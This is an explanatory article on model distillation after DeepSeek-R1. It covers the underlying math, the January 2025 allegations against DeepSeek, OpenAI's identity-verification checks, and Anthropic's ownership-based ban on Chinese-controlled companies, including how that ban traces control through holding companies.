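# How US AI developers restricted access to stop Chinese companies training on their models' outputs after DeepSeek-R1

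## Distillation and the release of DeepSeek-R1

Since early 2025 the main US AI developers have tightened access to their strongest models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, introduced identity checks for some customers in April 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, barred companies under Chinese control that September. Developers also hide or alter part of what their models show. One purpose is to prevent distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Distillation became a public controversy after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Within ten days OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

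### Weights, outputs and reasoning traces

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Its weights probably fill a file of several terabytes, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). Helen Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and was on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

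Whoever holds that file can run the model without its developer and can modify it at will. Some developers publish theirs, which makes the model "open-weight". OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves and sell access, to business customers mostly through an application programming interface (API). This is a paid connection through which a customer's software sends requests and receives answers. An API customer can pile up millions of answers and still not have the model. If the developer closes the account, the answers are all that remains. Distillation works on those answers, so it cannot take a model wholesale, as Toner told the senators, though it can let a company speed up or skip parts of its own training. (Theft of the weights would give a rival the model itself.)

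Some of a model's outputs are more useful than others for training another model. Models of the kind that OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024 write a long reasoning trace before they answer, in which they work through the problem, check steps and abandon approaches that fail. The answer to a competition mathematics problem may be a single number, but the trace contains the steps that lead to it. Developers can choose whether to let customers read the trace, and OpenAI hid o1's.

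### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, three Google researchers who wanted to reduce the computation needed to run large models. The paper starts from the observation that a trained classifier assigns some probability to every wrong answer, and that these small probabilities carry information. For example, a classifier is unlikely to mistake a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. The label "car" doesn't include this information about which wrong answers are more plausible.

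The classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. A function called the softmax turns the teacher's logits $v_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature. It normally equals 1, and a higher value flattens the distribution so that the unlikely classes become visible. The student has its own logits and its own probabilities $q_i^{(T)}$, and training minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

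$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i^{(T)}\log q_i^{(T)}\Big)+(1-\alpha)\Big(-\log q_y^{(1)}\Big)$$

The left-hand term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The right-hand term is the standard penalty for giving the correct class $y$ a low probability. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when they gave the right-hand term a much lower weight than the left-hand one. The factor $T^2$ offsets the effect of raising the temperature, which shrinks the gradients from the teacher's probabilities by a factor of roughly $T^2$.

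If the teacher gives the BMW photograph logits of 8 for car, 4 for truck and 0 for carrot, the probabilities at $T=1$ are about 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003, which is hardly different from the bare label. At $T=4$ they become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If one student has the same logits as the teacher and a second has the truck and carrot logits swapped (8, 0, 4), the ordinary penalty is 0.018 for both, since both give "car" the same probability. But the matching term, which uses the teacher's probabilities at $T=4$, is 0.83 for the first student and 0.99 for the second, before the factor $T^2$.

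On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors after ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match a larger network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. The larger network made 67. In another version of the experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single number in the small network, its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the larger network gave for images of other digits.

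### Training on the teacher's text

Language models can use the same method at every token, but the student's developer then needs the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary each time. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, tried something simpler with translation models. The teacher translated every sentence in the training set, and the student then trained on those translations as if people had written them. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's text made up of tokens $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_n$, the loss is

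$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log q(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. If the student gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02. Training changes the student's weights to bring that sum down. This is also the loss for ordinary training on human text; only the author of the text has changed.

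This formula uses only the teacher's text, so access through an API is enough. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which describes a specialist model for statistics built in this way, notes that a closed API often makes the teacher's logits impossible to get, while its text is available to any paying customer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter analysis by a developer of open models, argues that matching probabilities is not possible at all through commercial APIs, and that what people now call distillation is better described as making synthetic training data.

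A single written answer captures only a small part of what a teacher model could have produced. In Kim and Rush's German–English experiments, the teacher's chosen translation accounted on average for only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Even so, from English to German, training a student model on the teacher's text worked better than training it to match the teacher's probabilities word by word. The best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality.

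For reasoning models, the clearest demonstration comes from DeepSeek itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the company's paper on the model, describes training smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 samples made with R1 and its training pipeline, most of them with full reasoning traces. A distilled model with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition. A model of the same size and family that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, instead of on those samples, solved 47.0%. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9%, against 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is much stronger in general but does not reason at length.

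Such a dataset is inexpensive. DeepSeek's samples averaged 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion in total. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, according to VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*. At that price, the dataset would cost roughly $260,000, not counting discarded attempts, although o1's customers would not have received the traces.

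DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. This filtering matters because a teacher's reasoning can be wrong. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions against treating a teacher's rationales as ground truth. A bad match between teacher and student can also do harm. Interconnects reports many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse.

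### The teacher as grader

A teacher can also help without writing anything for the student to copy. In reinforcement learning the student writes its own attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek's method compares attempts at the same question. If attempt $i$ scores $r_i$, its "advantage" is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

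If one of four attempts is right (score 1) and the other three are wrong (score 0), the right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training pushes the student towards the right attempt and away from the wrong ones. For R1, DeepSeek mostly used sixteen attempts per question.

A simple program can score mathematics and code but not essays or advice, so developers use another model to judge those. DeepSeek had its own earlier model, V3, compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. It then trained a separate scoring model on the 66,000 pairs that had a clear winner. A company that sends such comparisons to a competitor's API is distilling the judgement of the competitor's model. Hiding the reasoning trace does little to stop this, because the company only needs to know which answer the model prefers.

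Reinforcement learning also limits how much a teacher model can help. Most of the computing goes into generating attempts, which the student model has to produce itself. Interconnects concludes that distillation from a stronger model has become harder as reinforcement learning has become more important.

### Where terms of service draw the line

AI companies routinely distill their own large models into small ones that are cheaper to run. Toner cites Google's Gemini Flash models as an example. Academics also distill commercial models, which she describes as largely accepted as long as they are not building a commercial competitor.

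OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers to use outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products, and also forbid "model extraction or stealing attacks". An OpenAI services agreement has the same ban on competing models, subject to a "Permitted Exception". Anthropic's *Commercial terms* prohibit using its services to build a competing product, including by training a competing model. Distillation that violates such terms is a breach of contract. It is called unauthorised distillation, though companies and US agencies also describe it as illicit, adversarial or malicious. The clauses apply equally to US and Chinese companies.

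US developers' restrictions on training with their models' outputs had little visible effect before 2025. According to Interconnects, American academics and builders of open models worried about these restrictions a good deal in 2022 and 2023, but the worry faded during 2024, and no developer had taken action against the smaller model builders. By contrast, DeepSeek (2025) told customers in R1's release note that they could use the API's outputs for distillation.

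### What DeepSeek released

R1 began as V3-Base, a model of 671 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained on web pages and e-books. In a first experiment, R1-Zero, the company applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, rewarding only correct final answers and the required format, without giving it examples of reasoning. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning traces grew longer as training went on, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To produce R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, more reinforcement learning, a round of training on the 800,000 samples and a final round of reinforcement learning.

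R1 came close to o1, OpenAI's best public reasoning model. Guo and colleagues report that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 against 79.2% for o1, and 65.9% against 63.4% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. o1 scored higher on graduate-level science questions (75.7% to 71.5%) and on a test of code editing (61.7% to 53.3%). These are DeepSeek's own comparisons, but within a week, votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between anonymous models, had also put R1 level with o1 for first place after the site corrected for style.

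This alarmed US developers for several reasons. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version in December, so its lead in a new kind of model had lasted about four months. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, about a twenty-seventh of o1's price. It published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, so anyone could download the model and it could not be recalled. It did all this under US export controls on advanced chips. On Monday 27 January, technology stocks tied to AI lost almost $1 trillion in market value.

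DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Rival models are thought to have cost tens of millions. If R1 had learned from OpenAI's models, its low cost depended partly on money OpenAI had already spent, which made the issue commercial as well as contractual.

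### The allegations of January 2025

The most specific allegation came from unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), published on 29 January. They said security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had seen people taking a large amount of data out through OpenAI's API the previous autumn, and believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek. Microsoft told OpenAI, and the two companies were investigating. Microsoft declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not immediately reply.

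David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had gone further the day before. He said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models, but did not describe the evidence. He also predicted that the leading US companies would spend the next few months "taking steps to try and prevent distillation".

OpenAI's public statements were more cautious. The company said it was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models" (Semafor, *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model*, 2025). It told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation, but declined to give details when Fortune asked (Nolan, *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*, 2025). It did say that it and Microsoft had found attempts to distill its models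 and had closed the accounts involved.

None of the three had released account records, a count of exchanges or an analysis of R1's outputs. Even if Microsoft's suspicion was right, heavy API use in autumn 2024 does not show what the data was for. It could have gone into R1, V3 or neither. V3, which DeepSeek released that December, had already set off rumours of distillation. Nolan points out that o1's visible answers, laid out step by step, might have been enough to help train a rival even though the reasoning trace was hidden, but that OpenAI would struggle to prove anything without data from inside DeepSeek. The models that DeepSeek openly called "distilled" were not evidence either way, because they were trained on R1's outputs. DeepSeek's researchers later told referees for the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. This denial became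 public when the journal published the R1 paper in September 2025.

### Restrictions already in force

China's access to American AI was already limited before R1. The US government had restricted exports of advanced chips, and from 2023 the rules covered the Nvidia H800, which DeepSeek says it mainly used to train R1. In mid-2024 the Treasury proposed limits on American investment in Chinese AI. OpenAI did not include China in its list of countries where its services were available, but many Chinese developers used its models through virtual private networks, which disguise where a connection comes from.

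In June 2024 OpenAI moved to enforce its list of supported countries. It told developers in China that it would start blocking their access in July, and a spokeswoman confirmed "additional steps to block API traffic" from unsupported regions, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024). The company gave no clear reason. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) dates the block to 9 July and lists North Korea, Iran and Russia among the other unsupported countries. Chinese suppliers such as Alibaba and Zhipu AI quickly invited the affected developers to switch to their models.

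The activity Microsoft's researchers reported took place that autumn, after the block had begun. If they were right about who was behind it, a group linked to DeepSeek was still drawing large amounts of data from OpenAI's API months after OpenAI set out to cut off access from China. A regional block filters requests by where they appear to come from, so it does not establish who is behind an account.

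## OpenAI's identity checks for advanced API access

In April 2025, less than three months after R1's release, OpenAI introduced a status called Verified Organization for API customers who proved their identity. It gave them access to OpenAI's newest models and to some features withheld from other customers. An organisation here means the account that pays for API use, whether it belongs to a lone developer or a large company.

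### How the check worked

*OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025) reports that OpenAI verified an organisation through one person's government-issued ID. The ID had to come from a country that OpenAI's API supports, and it could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI warned that some organisations would not be eligible and suggested that they check again later. In the meantime, they could keep using the models they already had.

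It was unclear which countries' IDs OpenAI accepted. China is not on OpenAI's list of supported countries, so a Chinese identity card should have failed. But OpenAI also said that it accepted IDs from more than 200 countries, which leaves out very few, and customers had to start the process to find out whether their country was included.

A developer described the verification steps in a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *OpenAI Non-Announcement*. The customer opened the organisation's settings and had to register a payment method, even with prepaid credit in the account. OpenAI then sent the customer to Persona, an identity-checking company. Persona asked for a selfie and a photograph of the ID, which had to be taken on the spot with a camera rather than uploaded as a file. Persona says it compares the details on the ID with official databases, tests whether the selfie shows a live person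 and matches the face to the photo on the document. According to *OpenAI API Organization Authentication*, a guide by the software company ax Inc., the ID holder has to do this in person.

In another forum thread, *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, OpenAI's support staff explained that an organisation with a valid ID should still expect the "unable to verify" message if it had tripped an "integrity flag", which they didn't define. They also said that some large customers could use the new models without verification if they belonged to "trust groups", which OpenAI chose partly by the age of the account and the quality of its billing record.

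### What verification unlocked

The check first applied to o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that OpenAI released that April. OpenAI sorts API customers into five tiers, mainly by how much they have paid. Customers in tiers 1 to 3 needed verification to use either model. Most customers in tiers 4 and 5 could use both models without it, but they needed it to stream o3's answers (receive them piece by piece as the model writes) or read reasoning summaries.

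OpenAI required verification for o3's reasoning summaries, which are short accounts of the hidden reasoning trace, except from some organisations to which it had already given access. OpenAI's help text from that month, which a developer copied into *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*, lists summaries for o1, o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini among the features that verification unlocked. Soon afterwards OpenAI required the same verification for its image model, gpt-image-1. By mid-2025 it offered o3-pro on the same terms as o3, according to help text copied into *03 api access generates a 404 (Not Found) error*. After GPT-5 came out, unverified developers complained that they could not use many of its versions either.

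The requirements have since become stricter. OpenAI's current help page, *API Organization Verification*, no longer mentions 90 days. A person can verify one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to blocked access. OpenAI accepts only physical documents, including passports, driver's licences, national identity cards and residence permits, and its staff cannot override a result. It may also require business verification, for which a company supplies its legal name, address, registration or tax number and intended use of the models. OpenAI can check these details against official records. The page doesn't list the models that need verification, and approval for one product may not carry over to another.

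### Was distillation a target?

OpenAI said that "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies and that verification would "mitigate unsafe use of AI" while keeping advanced models available to everyone else. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts* reports that the company did not respond when asked which threats it had in mind. Earlier that year, OpenAI had published research on people using its models for surveillance and romance scams.

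Others suspected a commercial motive as well, though they were inferring it, mostly from the timing. Singh suggested that the process might help prevent intellectual property theft, and pointed to the Bloomberg report about data leaving OpenAI's API in late 2024. The trade publication Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) mentioned the check alongside OpenAI's removal of accounts from China and North Korea. The market research firm Forrester's note *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* said OpenAI probably wanted to block developers in "rogue" countries and to tie each developer to a single client organisation. A developer who started the forum thread *We need to talk about org verification* treated distillation as the whole explanation.

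The list of restricted features is better evidence, though it is mixed. A company training its own reasoning model would want summaries of the model's reasoning, while someone running a romance scam would have little use for them. OpenAI withheld the summaries even from large customers that it trusted with o3 itself, which fits the distillation theory well. The restriction on streaming doesn't fit the theory, because unverified tier 5 customers could still get the same text from o3 all at once. OpenAI may have wanted to screen whole answers before sending them, but it did not explain the restriction. The restriction on the image model looks more like a precaution against faked pictures.

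OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed that the April 2025 check was aimed at distillation. It came closest in January 2025, before the check existed, when it told Fortune that its measures to protect its intellectual property included "a careful process for which frontier capabilities to include in released models". Withholding reasoning summaries from unidentified customers would fit this description. OpenAI has since been open about closing accounts to stop distillation. In November 2026 it said it was banning thousands or even tens of thousands of linked accounts a week and wanted distillers to get less material, more slowly and at a higher cost, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report. Distillation was therefore probably one purpose of the identity check, though the evidence is circumstantial.

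### How a limit on IDs raises costs

An identity check makes it harder for customers to return after OpenAI closes their accounts. In addition to a new email address and payment card, they need a person who has not recently used their ID for verification. OpenAI can also link accounts that share an ID, pursue a named person if someone breaks its terms, and reject documents from unsupported regions even if the customer uses a virtual private network. Sean McHale, a technology consultant, compared the process to the "know your customer" rules that cryptocurrency businesses follow to prevent money laundering.

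How much this costs a distiller depends on how quickly OpenAI closes the distiller's accounts. Suppose that an operator wants to keep 100 verified organisations running for 360 days, and that OpenAI closes each one after $L$ days. The operator needs 100 IDs to begin with and another 100 approvals every $L$ days. Under the 2025 rule each ID becomes usable again after 90 days, so for values of $L$ that divide evenly into 90 the total is

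$$\text{IDs needed}=100\times\frac{90}{L}$$

If the accounts last 30 days, the operator uses 100 IDs on day 0, another 100 on day 30 and another 100 on day 60. The first 100 can be used again on day 90, so 300 IDs are enough. If each person can verify only once, as OpenAI's current wording suggests, every replacement account needs a new person.

| OpenAI closes each account after | IDs needed with a 90-day limit | IDs needed if each works only once |
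|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 100 |
| 90 days | 100 | 400 |
| 30 days | 300 | 1,200 |
| 10 days | 900 | 3,600 |

The middle column is correct only if OpenAI lets people verify again after banning their organisation. If it doesn't, the right-hand column applied in 2025 too.

An operator whom OpenAI never catches may need only one ID. At about six responses a minute, an unremarkable rate for a busy software company, a single account could match DeepSeek's 800,000 samples in 90 days. Distillers spread their requests over many accounts largely to avoid notice and survive bans, so identity checks are mainly effective when combined with good detection.

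OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to one campaign it uncovered in 2026, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). Finding 15,000 people willing to show a passport would be hard, but the ID check covers only certain API models and features, so many of those accounts may never have faced it. Around 2 November 2026, OpenAI began to limit how many paid ChatGPT accounts could share a device or payment card, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). These limits work like the limit on IDs but are probably easier to get around, because one person can own several devices and cards.

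### What the check cannot see

A genuine ID shows who took part in the check, but not whom that person works for. *We need to talk about org verification*, written by a developer, points out that a distiller could pay other people to verify or use stolen accounts, though it concedes that neither is easy on a small budget. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes vendors who use hijacked IDs and resell access to American models in China. Because OpenAI accepts driver's licences and residence permits, a Chinese citizen living in a supported country could presumably pass without any deception.

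The check also covers only one person per organisation, but anyone with the organisation's API key can send requests. In April 2025, Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, criticised OpenAI for not verifying individual users. Litan called the measure a "baby step" and warned that criminals could take over a login that had already passed. Criminals have done something similar with stolen API keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that stole AI keys while breaking into companies and used one of them for about three weeks to attack others. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has partly addressed hijacked logins by requiring users of its most advanced cybersecurity models to sign in with a physical security key, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. Ordinary API customers don't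 face this requirement.

Legitimate customers can hide the end user too. Many companies build products on OpenAI's API and pass on requests from their own customers, whom OpenAI has never checked. Resellers do the same without permission. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that concealed the source of the requests, as Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. (DeepSeek had earlier denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples for R1.)

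The identity check cannot stop a verified customer from passing on the answers they receive. The customer can store the text, sell it or publish it as a dataset, and a company that OpenAI would have turned away can then train on it. This would probably break OpenAI's terms, and the ID on file might help OpenAI identify who was responsible, but it would not help recover the text.

### Developers' objections

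Many developers objected to handing over biometric data for what they saw as an ordinary business service. One wrote that the only others to have asked them for anything comparable were the US government, for access to tax records, and a bank, for a large transfer from abroad.

Much of the anger was about what happens to the documents. In a passage of its privacy policy quoted on the forum, Persona promises to destroy scans of facial geometry when verification is complete or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, unless the law requires otherwise. The passage gives no limit for images of the ID itself, and the developer who quoted it concluded that Persona "presumably" keeps them indefinitely. The same developer found that Persona's software lets business customers retrieve a person's ID, so OpenAI could look at the documents, but this isn't evidence that it routinely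 does.

Some developers thought the process was illegal. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires freely given consent for this use of biometric data, and one developer argued that OpenAI breached this rule because customers who refused had no equivalent way to get the models. The argument is reasonable, although the developer was not a lawyer and noted that the law allows some exceptions. A claim that OpenAI was violating Oregon law looks weaker. The statute restricts machine-reading of the code on a driver's licence, but the text posted on the forum lets businesses scan it to verify the identity of someone who isn't paying in cash. They may not store or share data scanned for that purpose, so retention would again be the main issue.

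Other customers were willing to verify their identity but could not. In *Organization could not be verified*, one reported that the process had failed with a passport, a driver's licence and a national ID card. A developer in Poland had only the government's digital versions of such documents, which the process rejected. The 90-day limit also blocked people it was presumably not meant for, such as a developer who verified a personal account first and then could not use the same ID for the business account that needed it. OpenAI's support staff suggested using another ID or waiting 90 days.

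Another customer complained of sending incorporation papers and several forms of ID without getting a useful reply. The customer had also agreed to share data with OpenAI in exchange for free use of models that turned out to require verification. OpenAI apologised for the effort involved and said it had approved the organisation on 11 August 2025.

The staff blamed most of the recent failures on reused IDs and on a fault affecting accounts that had just moved up a tier. They promised clearer messages and said they could make rare exceptions. They don't seem to have answered the privacy complaints on the forum. These threads can't show how common wrongful rejections were, since people whose verification went smoothly had little reason to post. But every customer who wanted the restricted features had to give up some privacy, though probably only a few were distilling. Toner described this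 problem to the Senate in general terms, saying that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

### Anthropic's more selective checks

Anthropic introduced identity checks later than OpenAI and asks for ID more selectively. According to its help page *Identity verification on Claude*, users may see a request when they try to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks" or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Anthropic doesn't publish the signals that prompt an integrity check. Signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country would be obvious candidates, because in both cases someone other than the person who opened the account may be using it.

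Such a system spares most honest customers from having to show ID. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts are distilling, and the warning signs flag 90 of those and 1% of the rest. The company then asks about 1,090 customers for ID instead of 100,000, but about 1,000 of them are innocent, and ten distillers are never asked. A distiller who is asked can abandon the account and keep the outputs it has already collected, whereas OpenAI's check comes before the customer receives any restricted outputs. A selective check therefore depends even more on early detection.

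Anthropic also uses Persona and answers some of the questions that OpenAI's customers raised. Persona holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic says it can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy them to its own systems or train models on them. Users get several attempts, can contact Anthropic if they still fail, and can appeal if Anthropic bans them. OpenAI tells unsuccessful applicants that it can't give further details about the decision, and that any right to retry or appeal will appear in the notice they receive.

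## Anthropic's ban on companies under Chinese control

On 4 September 2025 Anthropic began restricting access to Claude by company ownership as well as location. Under the earlier location-based restrictions, a company in China could still buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) attributes the change to companies from restricted regions still using Claude "through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries". The Financial Times pointed to a growing number of such subsidiaries in Singapore, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*.

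### What the rule covers

Anthropic bars companies and organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control from" places where it does not permit its products, regardless of where they operate. This includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". The rule took effect immediately and also applies to customers who use Claude through another company's cloud service.

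China is the only country that Anthropic named. *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (Dawn, 2025), an AFP report, lists Russia, North Korea and Iran among the other countries whose companies already had no access. *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* (Outlook Business) describes the ban as covering countries that Anthropic considers adversarial. The rule's wording is broader, because it depends on whether Anthropic permits its products in a country, regardless of that country's relations with the United States. Anthropic can therefore change which companies the rule covers by editing its list of supported regions.

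Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make its policy on supported regions part of the contract with customers. They also require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the policy.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic first argued that companies controlled by authoritarian states can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they would struggle to refuse, wherever they operate and whatever their staff personally want. It then argued that subsidiaries could use Claude to build applications that end up serving hostile armed forces and intelligence services. It raised distillation last and more tentatively, saying these companies "could also potentially" use Claude to advance their own AI development, and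 so compete with technology companies from the US and allied countries.

Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive also put the military and intelligence risk first in an interview with the Financial Times. The rule also fitted the company's wider politics. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei had publicly argued for technology sanctions on China, particularly after DeepSeek's success. Anthropic might well have adopted the rule even if nobody had distilled a model.

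The reasons for the ban overlap in practice. The material a government could demand from a customer is mainly its prompts, Claude's answers and any software built with them. A subsidiary that used Claude only for ordinary business could still have to hand Claude's answers to a parent company that trains models.

### Following ownership through a holding company

Suppose a company in Beijing owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, and the holding company owns 60% of an operating firm, also in Singapore. Does the Beijing company own more than 50% of the operating firm "indirectly"? One way to answer is to multiply the stakes:

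$$0.6\times0.6=0.36$$

At 36%, the operating firm would be below the threshold and could keep Claude.

The other way is to follow control down the chain. Let $B$ be the set of barred companies, which at first contains only those with headquarters in an unsupported region, and let $s_{jf}$ be the share of firm $f$ that company $j$ owns. Add to $B$ every firm for which

$$\sum_{j\in B}s_{jf}>0.5$$

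and repeat until no more firms qualify. The holding company joins $B$ in the first round because the Beijing company owns 60% of it. The operating firm joins in the second round, because a company now in $B$ owns 60% of that firm too.

One method measures a share of profits, and the other measures control. If all shares carry equal rights, the Beijing company is entitled to 36% of the operating firm's profits. But it has enough votes to choose who runs the holding company, which has enough votes to choose who runs the operating firm. In a chain of four 51% stakes, the company at the top has a claim on less than 7% of the last firm's profits but can still control it.

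Anthropic's wording supports the second method. The ban covers firms subject to "control", and the word "includes" makes majority ownership only one example of control. The argument about legal compulsion also supports this method, since the parent can pass an order down the chain however small its share of the profits. However, Anthropic does not define "indirectly", so the operating firm's lawyers could argue that 36% is under the threshold. They would then have to explain why a firm whose management ultimately answers to Beijing is not under Chinese control.

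### Minority stakes, funds and founders

Other ownership structures are harder to classify. If a Chinese company owns 40% of a firm and thousands of small investors own the rest, the Chinese company may win every shareholder vote without having a majority. Anthropic's general language about control could cover this firm, but Anthropic doesn't specify a percentage below 50%, or a list of rights such as appointing directors, that would count as control. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* says that groups such as ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are cut off along with "any portfolio companies". That overstates the ban if it includes firms in which these groups hold only a small investment.

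A joint venture split equally between a Chinese and an American company also falls short of "more than 50%". Anthropic does not say whether it would add together the stakes of two unrelated Chinese companies that own 30% and 25% of a firm, but its use of the plural "companies" suggests that it would.

The people who supply an investment fund's money often don't cast its votes. For example, a manager in Singapore might run a fund whose capital comes mostly from China. If the test is control, the manager's independence should count for more than the origin of the money, but Anthropic has not explained how it treats such funds.

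The 50% sentence also refers only to ownership by companies, so it does not cover a Singapore start-up personally and wholly owned by a Chinese citizen who lives there. If the owner runs the start-up from Beijing, the general clause about control "from" an unsupported place seems to apply. A Chinese group cannot escape the rule by registering its top company in the Cayman Islands, but if it really moved its headquarters to Singapore, Anthropic would have to show that control still came from China.

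### How US government rules count ownership

The US government has dealt with the same problem for longer in its sanctions. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) blocks the property of listed people and organisations and forbids Americans to deal with them. Its 50% rule extends the block to any entity in which blocked parties together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. In OFAC's example, a blocked person owns 50% of one company, which owns 50% of another. The second company is also blocked, even though multiplying the two stakes would give the blocked person only 25% of it.

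Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025), a law firm's briefing, compares this to a light switch: once blocked owners reach 50%, OFAC treats the whole company as blocked. The briefing also has an example in which the method lets a company through. A listed company, A, owns 49% of B and 40% of C, and B owns the other 60% of C. Multiplication gives A a large majority of C:

$$0.49\times0.60+0.40=0.694$$

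But B is just below the threshold, so OFAC disregards B's stake in C and counts only A's direct 40%. C is therefore not blocked. Anthropic would have more room to act against a company like C, because its rule covers control as well as ownership.

The Commerce Department's rule came 25 days after Anthropic's. The department's export-control agency keeps an Entity List of organisations that exporters generally need a licence to supply. Before the new rule, a legally distinct subsidiary of a listed company escaped the restrictions unless the agency listed it separately. The research company Kharon has documented listed Chinese technology companies setting up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

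The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties own at least 50%. In the agency's example, two listed companies own 35% and 15% of Company C, so their combined 50% stake makes it restricted. Company C owns half of Company D, so the restrictions apply to D too.

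The Affiliates Rule is more explicit than Anthropic's ban about doubtful cases. A significant minority stake, or directors who sit on both boards, is a "red flag" that calls for further checks. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much, the exporter must resolve the question, obtain a licence or find an exception that applies. Exporters are liable even for innocent mistakes. The agency acknowledged that this would take more work than checking names against a list, especially for private companies that publish little about their owners. Anthropic faces the same difficulty, and its announcement does not specify how it will treat customers whose ownership is unclear.

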